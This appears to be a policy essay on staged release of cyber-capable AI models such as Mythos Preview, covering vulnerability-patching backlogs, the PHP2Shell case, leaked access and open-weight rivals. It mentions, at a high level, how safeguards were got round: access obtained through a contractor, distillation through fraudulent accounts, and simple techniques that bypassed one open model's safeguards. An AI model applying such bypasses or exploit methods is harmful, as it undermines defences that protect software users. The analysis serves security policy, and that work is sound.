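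The two methods have opposite weaknesses. Anthropic selected for a large D, but it left out everyone it had not thought of or could not review in time. Identity checks mainly reduce M by making it harder for criminals to get access and easier to trace those who do, but they don't show whether an applicant will repair anything important.

Joining a trusted programme does not always bring much extra capability. In August OpenAI divided its defence programme Daybreak into two tiers, Blue for common defensive work and Red for more sensitive research. In tests reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of advanced security requests, such as those for chains of exploits. The Blue version responded to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in the Red tier, responded to 95%. For this kind of work, Red access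 matters far more than Blue access, which is hardly better than what the public has.

By October Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's method. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that security professionals can apply to. Individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers, can apply for the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle tier covers exploit development and authorised break-in tests. It admits only organisations, which must show evidence such as professional certificates or a public record of flaws they have found. The top tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Glasswing members moved into this tier.

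The choice of users for GPT-5.6 Sol followed neither method. The US government asked OpenAI to limit the preview and, as Constantin reported, approved the partners one by one. Federal officials were evaluating the model at the time. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did the evaluation and that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part in the approval. The public got the model on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began, which left 20 organisations little time to find and repair flaws. The preview makes more sense as a way to give some customers the model while officials examined it than as a head start for defenders.

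### Who loses when others go first

In the lockdown models, the older people who waited longest also gained the most from waiting. But a small business without access to a new AI model waits mainly because the developer can't easily distinguish it from an attacker, and it gains only if other people's repairs reach its systems. Staged deployment therefore raises a harder question about fairness than ordered release from lockdown did.

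One complaint is that early access strengthens firms and countries that are already strong. Glasswing's named launch partners are all headquartered in the United States, as Mosk (2026) points out in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China or Russia. Mosk compares firms that had access with Chinese firms that did not, and concludes that the restricted release makes software security more unequal between countries. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most governments, central banks and organisations could come to depend on US firms for their security. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East reports that Germany's central bank publicly called for European access to Mythos, and that a minister in Singapore told parliament not to assume the country would always get new models early.

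Supporters can reply that when large suppliers such as Microsoft or the developers of Linux patch a flaw, customers in Kenya can install the patch just as customers in California can. This is a good answer for widely used software, but it does not cover programs that a bank in Nairobi wrote for itself. Access also widened. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos by April, and the June expansion reached NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes making such access systematic through schemes that give priority to security agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries, but other countries would still have to wait.

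Not everyone outside the United States wants a wider release. Yadav notes that the Swiss financial regulator FINMA called uncontrolled, broad availability of such models a "systemic risk" in itself.

Another reply is that the firms left out don't need the newest model. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle, which combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in the software library curl, while Mythos Preview found one. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, said that most companies could start looking for flaws with existing, cheaper models. If those models are good enough for defenders, leaving firms out is less unfair. But attackers can use the same models, so holding back the newest one also protects people less.

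It may still be partly right, because finding flaws and exploiting them are different tasks. On a test of exploit writing that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time. A defender can often repair a flaw without a working exploit, so a firm limited to public models may be hindered less than an attacker with the same limit.

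Vetting can also exclude people who do much of the world's security work alone or in small groups. About 7,200 outside researchers and teams received credit for finding at least one software flaw in 2024, and Mosk says they had no access to Mythos Preview. Companies often pay such researchers for each valid report. After the Glasswing launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They stayed in the market, and their move may have helped companies without access. But they lost ground to teams with Mythos Preview in the code they knew best.

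Open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone may use and change, are a harder case. A few volunteers may maintain a library that millions of people depend on, so their D can be as large as a big company's. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing. In August it added a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for maintainers, water systems, local governments, community banks and others with small budgets, starting in the United States.

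These programmes address the complaint about price better than the complaint about time. Credits don't pay for the hours volunteers need to check and fix what a model finds. Individuals also still can't apply for the Anthropic tier that covers exploit development, no matter how many people use their software.

Governments may also favour some companies over others. Yadav reports that the White House blocked an earlier plan to expand Glasswing from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. ABC News reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) that OpenAI did not name the approved customers when it announced the GPT-5.6 Sol preview. Competitors therefore could not see who had an advantage or why. According to Quartz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the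 company was still discussing a possible government stake. A government that owned part of a developer would have a financial interest in that developer's customers.

OpenAI did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It said the process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and that it had accepted the limits as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

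Defenders of a government role can answer that officials may know of threats that a company does not, and that voters can remove a government. Developers also have their own interests. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access, and notes that selective access lets the companies both restrict dangerous capabilities and earn money from them. Amazon and Google, both launch partners of Glasswing, are also investors in Anthropic. They would probably have qualified anyway because so much of the world runs on their software, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic decided the closer cases.

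Publishing the criteria would reduce this problem, whoever does the choosing. Anthropic's October programme lists the evidence applicants need for most of its tiers, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

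## Whether early access makes later release safer

People who recover from an infection become immune without further effort, but early users of an AI model have to fix software flaws themselves. Early release of a model therefore makes later releases safer only to the extent that early users finish these repairs before attackers get the same capability. Developers also learn about the model from its early users, but that does not fix the flaws in other people's software.

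### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

Software is the best place to test the premise, because researchers can count flaws and patches. Repair takes five steps. Someone finds a flaw, for example by having a model read the code and try inputs that might make the program misbehave. A person then verifies it, since models also report flaws that are harmless or don't exist. The software's maintainers then receive a private report, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch, because attackers can still use the flaw against any machine without it.

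Project Glasswing greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

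Outsiders can't check most of these figures while the flaws remain secret, but public records are consistent with them. The research group Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large software organisations published each month. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview was announced. Companies usually publish a flaw in their own product once a patch is ready, so they were probably fixing far more flaws as well as finding more. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the rise may reflect more people looking for bugs.

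Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those. About 91% of the flaws checked were real, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic estimated that it had by then reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

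### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard showing how many of its open-source findings have passed each step. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the main totals in May and noted that "disclosed" here means reported to maintainers, not made public. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives the other May figures.

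| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In the 164 days between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by 3,491 and the number of patched ones by 532, or about 21 reports and 3 patches a day. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460. At the same rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

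If anything, 21 reports a day is too low, because the totals leave out some reports that were sent. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found many duplicates among its reports and in November stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn.

The backlog probably overstates the danger, however. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, and some of these will be false alarms that need no patch. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, in which case Anthropic has to look for the patch itself and may miss it.

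In May, Anthropic gave another reason for the low number of patches. Finders customarily give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and much of that time remained. This explanation was weaker by 2 November, more than five months after the last of the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had counted in May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch, though some of that 60% may be duplicates or false alarms.

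Patching has not sped up either. The dashboard showed 421 patches in late August (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). That works out to slightly more than three a day both before and after that date. The later figures best fit Anthropic's remaining explanation, that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

A second queue has formed, of flaws waiting to be reported. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Other people had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many that are real. Outside firms had not yet looked at another 31,600 or so candidate flaws. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, had warned about this in June. Garrity (2026) calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*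 that sending every candidate flaw to maintainers would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. Other researchers would find many of the same flaws in the meantime, and attackers might too.

Firms that repair their own code patch flaws much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. The comparison is rough, since many companies were working in parallel and their flaws may have been easier to fix. But these companies did not have to wait for outside volunteers, and they were using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. Having control over the code and staff to repair it seems to have mattered more for them than early access to the strongest model.

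### Doubts about the results

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) questioned from the start how much Glasswing depended on its special model. He pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced the published findings with older, cheaper, public models. If defenders can find the same flaws without early access, early access deserves less of the credit for repairing them. But Schneier also thought that AI finds flaws for repair more easily than it turns them into attacks. He expected the advantage this gives defenders to shrink as stronger models became public, so early access would help defenders more the sooner they used it.

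Schneier (2026) was blunter after the May update. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the dangerous flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

Anthropic has since published more details, and Garrity found several problems in them. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. The detailed list also included only 202 fixed flaws, compared with 421 on the dashboard. Timing may explain some of that gap, because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details.

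Garrity also cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl. Mythos reported five flaws in curl. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability.

These are good reasons to discount the headline numbers, but the effect would still be large. Even if only half of the 10,000 flaws that partners found were as serious as they thought, thousands of serious flaws would remain. The doubts matter more for the open-source results, where there are few patches.

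### When finding flaws faster adds risk

In Zhao and colleagues' preprint, patients are more likely to die when a wave of infections fills the hospitals. Maintainers' time is a similar bottleneck. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Other people's AI tools add to the load. PHP, a programming language, runs on about 70% of websites. Between 1 July and late October, its security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The team is a small group of volunteers and paid developers, one of whom reads every report and tries to reproduce it, according to Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles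 Your Reports* (2026).

An unpatched flaw differs from an infection, though, because it was there before anyone reported it. Reporting it adds risk only indirectly. The report takes up time that maintainers could have spent on a more dangerous flaw. It also lets more people know about the flaw, any of whom could leak it, and starts a countdown to publication that may end before the patch is ready.

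Slowing the search for flaws also carries a risk, because an unreported flaw remains open to any attacker who finds it, whereas a postponed infection does no harm in the meantime. Reporting the most serious flaws first and helping to write the patches makes more sense than stopping the search.

The backlog of unfixed flaws matters most if the developer opens the model to everyone while the backlog is still large. Attackers could then find many of the flaws that defenders had found months earlier, and early access would have protected only the users of software whose maintainers had kept up with the fixes. The same would happen if a rival released an equally capable model.

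### How a patch differs from immunity

Patches are better than immunity from infection in two respects. One patch can protect everybody who installs it, while an infection makes only one person immune. Developers can also produce a patch without anyone suffering an attack, whereas some of the young people who leave lockdown first will die.

A patch is therefore more like a vaccine. In the lockdown models, an approaching vaccine was a reason to keep everyone at home. Approaching patches are not necessarily a reason to keep a model from everyone, because some patches will exist only if defenders use that model, or one equally good at finding flaws. Vaccine researchers did not need anyone to leave lockdown early, so the case for an early cohort is stronger in cybersecurity than it was in the pandemic.

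Patches are worse than immunity in other respects. A person who isn't immune still benefits when most others are, because the disease has fewer ways to reach them. An unpatched server usually doesn't benefit when others are patched, since an attacker can scan the whole internet and contact it directly. A herd immunity threshold makes sense only for worms, which are malicious programs that spread from one machine to the next much like a disease.

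A patch can also make people who don't install it less safe, whereas one person's immunity to COVID-19 doesn't make others easier to infect. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch changed, and therefore where the flaw was. AI models make it faster to turn that knowledge into an exploit.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, PHP's maintainers released patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Under some conditions, the flaws let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

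The worse one involved what PHP does when a request uses up its allowed memory. A developer first noticed signs of it in 2024 while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older software or requiring changes to many add-ons. The security team needed consensus to decide and could not reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the developers, later called the delay "a structural failure".

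Early access to AI models broke the deadlock. On 30 July, the security firm Calif began examining PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). On 11 August, Calif reported a way to take over servers through the memory problem. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another method of attack on 24 August. Fixing the problem became the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation.

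Someone first noticed the flaw in 2024 without any of these models, so the models' main contribution was to prove how dangerous it was. Counts of new findings don't capture this benefit of early access. But the discovery also shows how short a head start can be. If separate teams can find the same weakness within two weeks, an attacker with similar tools could find it too.

Writing, testing and distributing the patches took another 71 days. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the maintainers staged this release as well, giving the patches to the largest web hosting companies before everyone else. This protected many websites at once without revealing the flaw to the public.

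The secrecy began to fail on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' reference numbers started circulating online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit, and the software company Chainguard released files containing the fix early on 21 October. In a statement quoted by Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

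The first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, days before the patches, and many more followed shortly after the patches came out (Arghire 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Whittaker suspects that the early attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws on their own. By 28 October, attackers had broken into 24 firewalls, including one on a network linked to the US government (Corvin 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*).

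Even so, the mass break-ins that Whittaker and others had expected did not happen in the first days. Whittaker credits the advance distribution of patches, and also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. But according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete.

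On balance, the PHP case supports the premise that early access makes later release safer. Defenders with early access proved the flaws were dangerous and had patches ready before most attackers could use them. If the same models had been public in August, attackers would have had ten weeks to look for the flaws while maintainers were still working on the patches.

But patches protect only the people who install them. Greig reports an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions of PHP so old that the project no longer updates them. By November, 12% of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard had been patched. If only half of affected systems installed each patch, only about 6% of the exposure would have gone. This illustration is pessimistic, because maintainers probably patch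 the worst flaws first and programs such as browsers mostly update themselves. But it shows why the number of flaws found, or even of patches released, is a poor measure of how safe a wider release would be.

### Biology and persuasion

Few repairs outside software spread so easily. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner offers a broader idea of what could take their place. The first model with a dangerous ability may be very expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, often within a couple of years. Toner therefore thinks it unrealistic to keep such an ability out of the wrong hands for ever. Society instead gets an "adaptation buffer", the time between a clear forecast of what a model will be able to do and that ability becoming widely available.

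For biology, Toner suggests using this time to screen orders for DNA and other key materials, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. A longer buffer allows more of this work, and developers can lengthen it by delaying wide access to the model, or researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* presents the suggestions as a sketch and leaves the details to experts. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what AI systems can do.

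Adaptation buffers are a good argument for delay, but a weaker one for staged deployment. A government can stockpile masks whether or not any laboratory has the new model. If a developer kept the model from everybody for two years, the buffer would be just as long as if it gave a small group access at the start. Early access improves preparation only where the model itself helps to build the defence.

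DNA screening is the most promising case. A company that makes DNA to order could ask the model to disguise a dangerous sequence, check whether its screening software still detected it, and share improved software with other manufacturers. This would work much like a software patch and would need only a few trusted users. It would not protect anyone from a manufacturer that doesn't screen its orders.

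Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a way to make already widespread models much more dangerous. In either case, a plan that relies on finishing the defences before the next release could fail even if every early user did useful work.

Persuasion is harder still to defend against, because there is no faulty code to correct. Psychologists have tried inoculation, in which people see weakened examples of manipulation and learn to recognise the technique. It protects people one at a time, and in experiments the effect tends to weaken over weeks or months, much as immunity fades. Early users could also help social media companies recognise campaigns written with the new model. One improved detector would protect everybody on a platform, but a campaigner can probably reword a message much more easily than an attacker can find another flaw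 in PHP.

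## Whether the stages can be kept apart

In the lockdown models, releasing groups in order saves lives only while the groups stay at least partly apart. Only the government in these models decides when to release each group, so nobody else can release the older group early.

An AI developer controls only its own model. Outsiders can get the same capability if a member of the first cohort shares or loses an account, or if a thief copies the weights. A rival can train a model on the first model's answers or develop the capability independently. Someone can also publish equally capable open weights. These routes range from access for a few people for a few weeks to permanent access for everybody, so a single contact rate like the one in Rampini's model can't describe them all.

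### Leaked access and stolen weights

Mythos Preview leaked on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. The leak involved a private group on the chat service Discord, one of whose members worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that member's access and guessed where the model was from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. Some of that knowledge came from an earlier hack of Mercor, an AI training company. According to The Next Web, the group was still using Mythos Preview two weeks later, when it gave Bloomberg a live demonstration. The group reportedly attacked nobody. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

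The 40 or so companies with access to the model probably employed thousands of people who could use it. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought that each added company made a leak more likely. If 5,000 people each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking their access, for example, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000, or about 63%. With 20,000 people, it would be 98%. A larger cohort can repair more software, but restricting access to that cohort is harder.

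Lindner also inferred that if a Discord group could get in, China must already have done so. That doesn't follow, because the group had a contractor's help, but outsiders can't rule out that China got in.

Letting a few hobbyists use an account is like allowing a little extra contact between age groups during a staged release from lockdown. They can do harm, but the developer can cut them off once it notices them. Stolen weights would be much worse, because a thief could run private copies, remove the safeguards and share the weights with others. Nobody has reported that the Discord group obtained the weights of Mythos Preview, but restricted weights can spread quickly. Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download.

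### Training on another model's answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does without having its weights, by training a weaker model on its answers. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms don't let rivals use it on Claude, and the company doesn't sell Claude in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude anyway. It said they had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often with the help of firms that resell access.

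The campaigns then grew. In a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare describes, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by operators affiliated with Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. It warned that the exchanges would help Chinese companies reach the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September the company had caught seven Chinese developers since its first report, and puts Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges.

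Restricting a model seems to obstruct distillation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. But the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's public model, while preparing its own GLM-5.3. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to another US developer's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker protection, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

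They also can't block distillation completely, because better general reasoning helps with nearly every task. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation could help a model reach dangerous cyber or biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its model Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. If the agencies are right, rivals start learning from a public release within days, which is a reason to delay it in addition to the risk that individual attackers might misuse the model.

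Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have shown how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. Anthropic campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and its case is stronger if those companies depend on copying American models.

### GPT-2 and its replica

OpenAI learned in 2019 that a rival could be as small as two people. That February, it published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news and spam. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written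 text.

OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 on 5 November, about eleven weeks after the replica appeared. During those weeks, OpenAI was still withholding the last stage of its release, although anyone could already download a similar model. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the replica probably did little damage. GPT-2 is therefore better evidence about how long a lead lasts than about how much harm a delay can prevent.

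### How quickly rivals matched Mythos Preview

A leading model now costs far more to train than two graduates could raise, but other large developers can afford it. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI was already close. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. A difference of one attempt in ten could easily be due to chance, but Mythos Preview had a clearer lead on the exploit-writing test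 mentioned earlier.

The forecast and the test results are compatible, because Anthropic was predicting when *many* companies would catch up. A single rival matters less if it also restricts access, as OpenAI did by reserving the more permissive versions of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders. Attackers still had to get past a developer's safeguards, but they now needed to defeat only the weaker of two sets.

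By July, four publicly available closed models had completed the same simulated attack, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's testing centre, which also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. For the July comparison, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A member of the public would have had to find a jailbreak first and risk losing their account.

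Open weights remove these obstacles, since anyone who downloads the model can strip out its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. In July, open-weight models were still well behind the leading models. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. It never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models did so in an average of 20.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer in August. Z.ai also staged its release, starting with selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), but the weights were public within about five weeks. Anthropic researchers judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's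 safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past Claude's.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* both estimate how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The latest figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Period or date | Skills | Lag of open-weight models |
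|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures don't show that the lag doubled during 2026, because the first two measure general ability and the last measures cyber skills. The cyber lag of six or seven months also complicates the claim about GLM-5.3. The model was released in August, so that lag puts it level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview, which means it had not quite caught up on that measure.

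Another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, soon performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published the model's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June and about seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. The release came about five months after Anthropic's forecast, slightly ahead of the earliest date the company had given. Although many companies may still need the full 12 months, one such model is enough for an attacker.

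### What a few months' delay is worth

A stage protects people only while attackers can't get the capability elsewhere. If a developer plans to keep the public waiting for T months, and an equally capable model without effective safeguards appears after L months, the protection lasts for T or L months, whichever is shorter. For Mythos Preview, L was between about four and seven months, depending on whether GLM-5.3 counts as its equal. The developer can lengthen L a little by withholding the model, because a model the public can't use is harder to distil.

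Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* observes that restricting a release "only buys time". Supporters of staging can agree and reply that defenders need that time. The delay only has to outlast the repairs. Mozilla announced its Firefox fixes two weeks after the launch of Glasswing, so a short delay was enough for those. But by late August, when GLM-5.3 appeared, volunteer maintainers had patched only a few hundred of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, and thousands more were waiting. The same few months therefore helped users of well-staffed software projects much more than users of volunteer-run ones.

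Even a finished patch can reach users too late to protect them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 each, the model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. If a victim merely loaded a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords. Defenders therefore need to use the delay to deliver patches as well as write them.

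Critics of restriction answer that it mainly burdens honest users, because a hospital obeys a developer's terms while criminals steal accounts or buy access from resellers. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the Discord group had access to Mythos Preview before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, did. In June, while expanding Glasswing to about 200 organisations, Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

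Open models can also help defenders who have nothing better. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, an AI safety researcher, thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

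The misuse Anthropic has found suggests that restricting access holds attackers back while a capability is scarce. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company disrupted operations by suspected state spies, extortionists and other criminals, who used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, it found no such misuse of Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic may have missed some, and because Fable was open to the public, safeguards rather than restricted access explain part of this result. But if restrictions stopped only honest people, more attackers would probably have used the strongest models.

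This argument no longer holds once an open-weight model is as capable as the restricted one. Attackers can then use the open model, so a longer wait doesn't protect anyone from them. Honest users can download it too, so the restriction harms them less than before. It still hurts small organisations, such as schools and local water companies, that may not have the staff to run a model themselves.

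## What early users reveal, and when to open the next stage

Releasing a product to a small group first can be worthwhile even if it leads to no fixes, because it limits how many people an unpredicted harm affects before someone notices. The lockdown models leave this benefit out because modellers have to decide in advance how contagious and deadly the disease is. Drug trials and software updates are clearer examples of the benefit.

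### One volunteer first

On 13 March 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to people for the first time. Six healthy volunteers received it about ten minutes apart, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. *TGN1412*, a history of the drug, recounts that the volunteers' immune cells released large amounts of signalling proteins and all six became gravely ill. They survived after intensive care. The reaction took about an hour to become obvious, and by then the staff had dosed all or nearly all of the group.

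A British expert group later recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to only one person, then waiting long enough for a bad reaction to appear (CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* summarises its advice). In London, waiting two hours after the first volunteer would probably have spared the other five. The benefit would have come entirely from information, since nobody would have become immune to anything in that time.

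One volunteer would have been enough because the harm was nearly certain, quick and easy to see. The harm took longer to appear in a 2016 trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France. Earlier groups had taken lower doses without serious harm. The next group of six took a higher dose every day, and nothing alarming happened until the fifth evening, when one man went to hospital. The staff gave the other five their next dose the following morning, before they understood how ill he was. He died a week after entering hospital, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, and several of the others had neurological symptoms. The lower doses had revealed little about the danger of the higher one, and nobody acted on the first warning in time.

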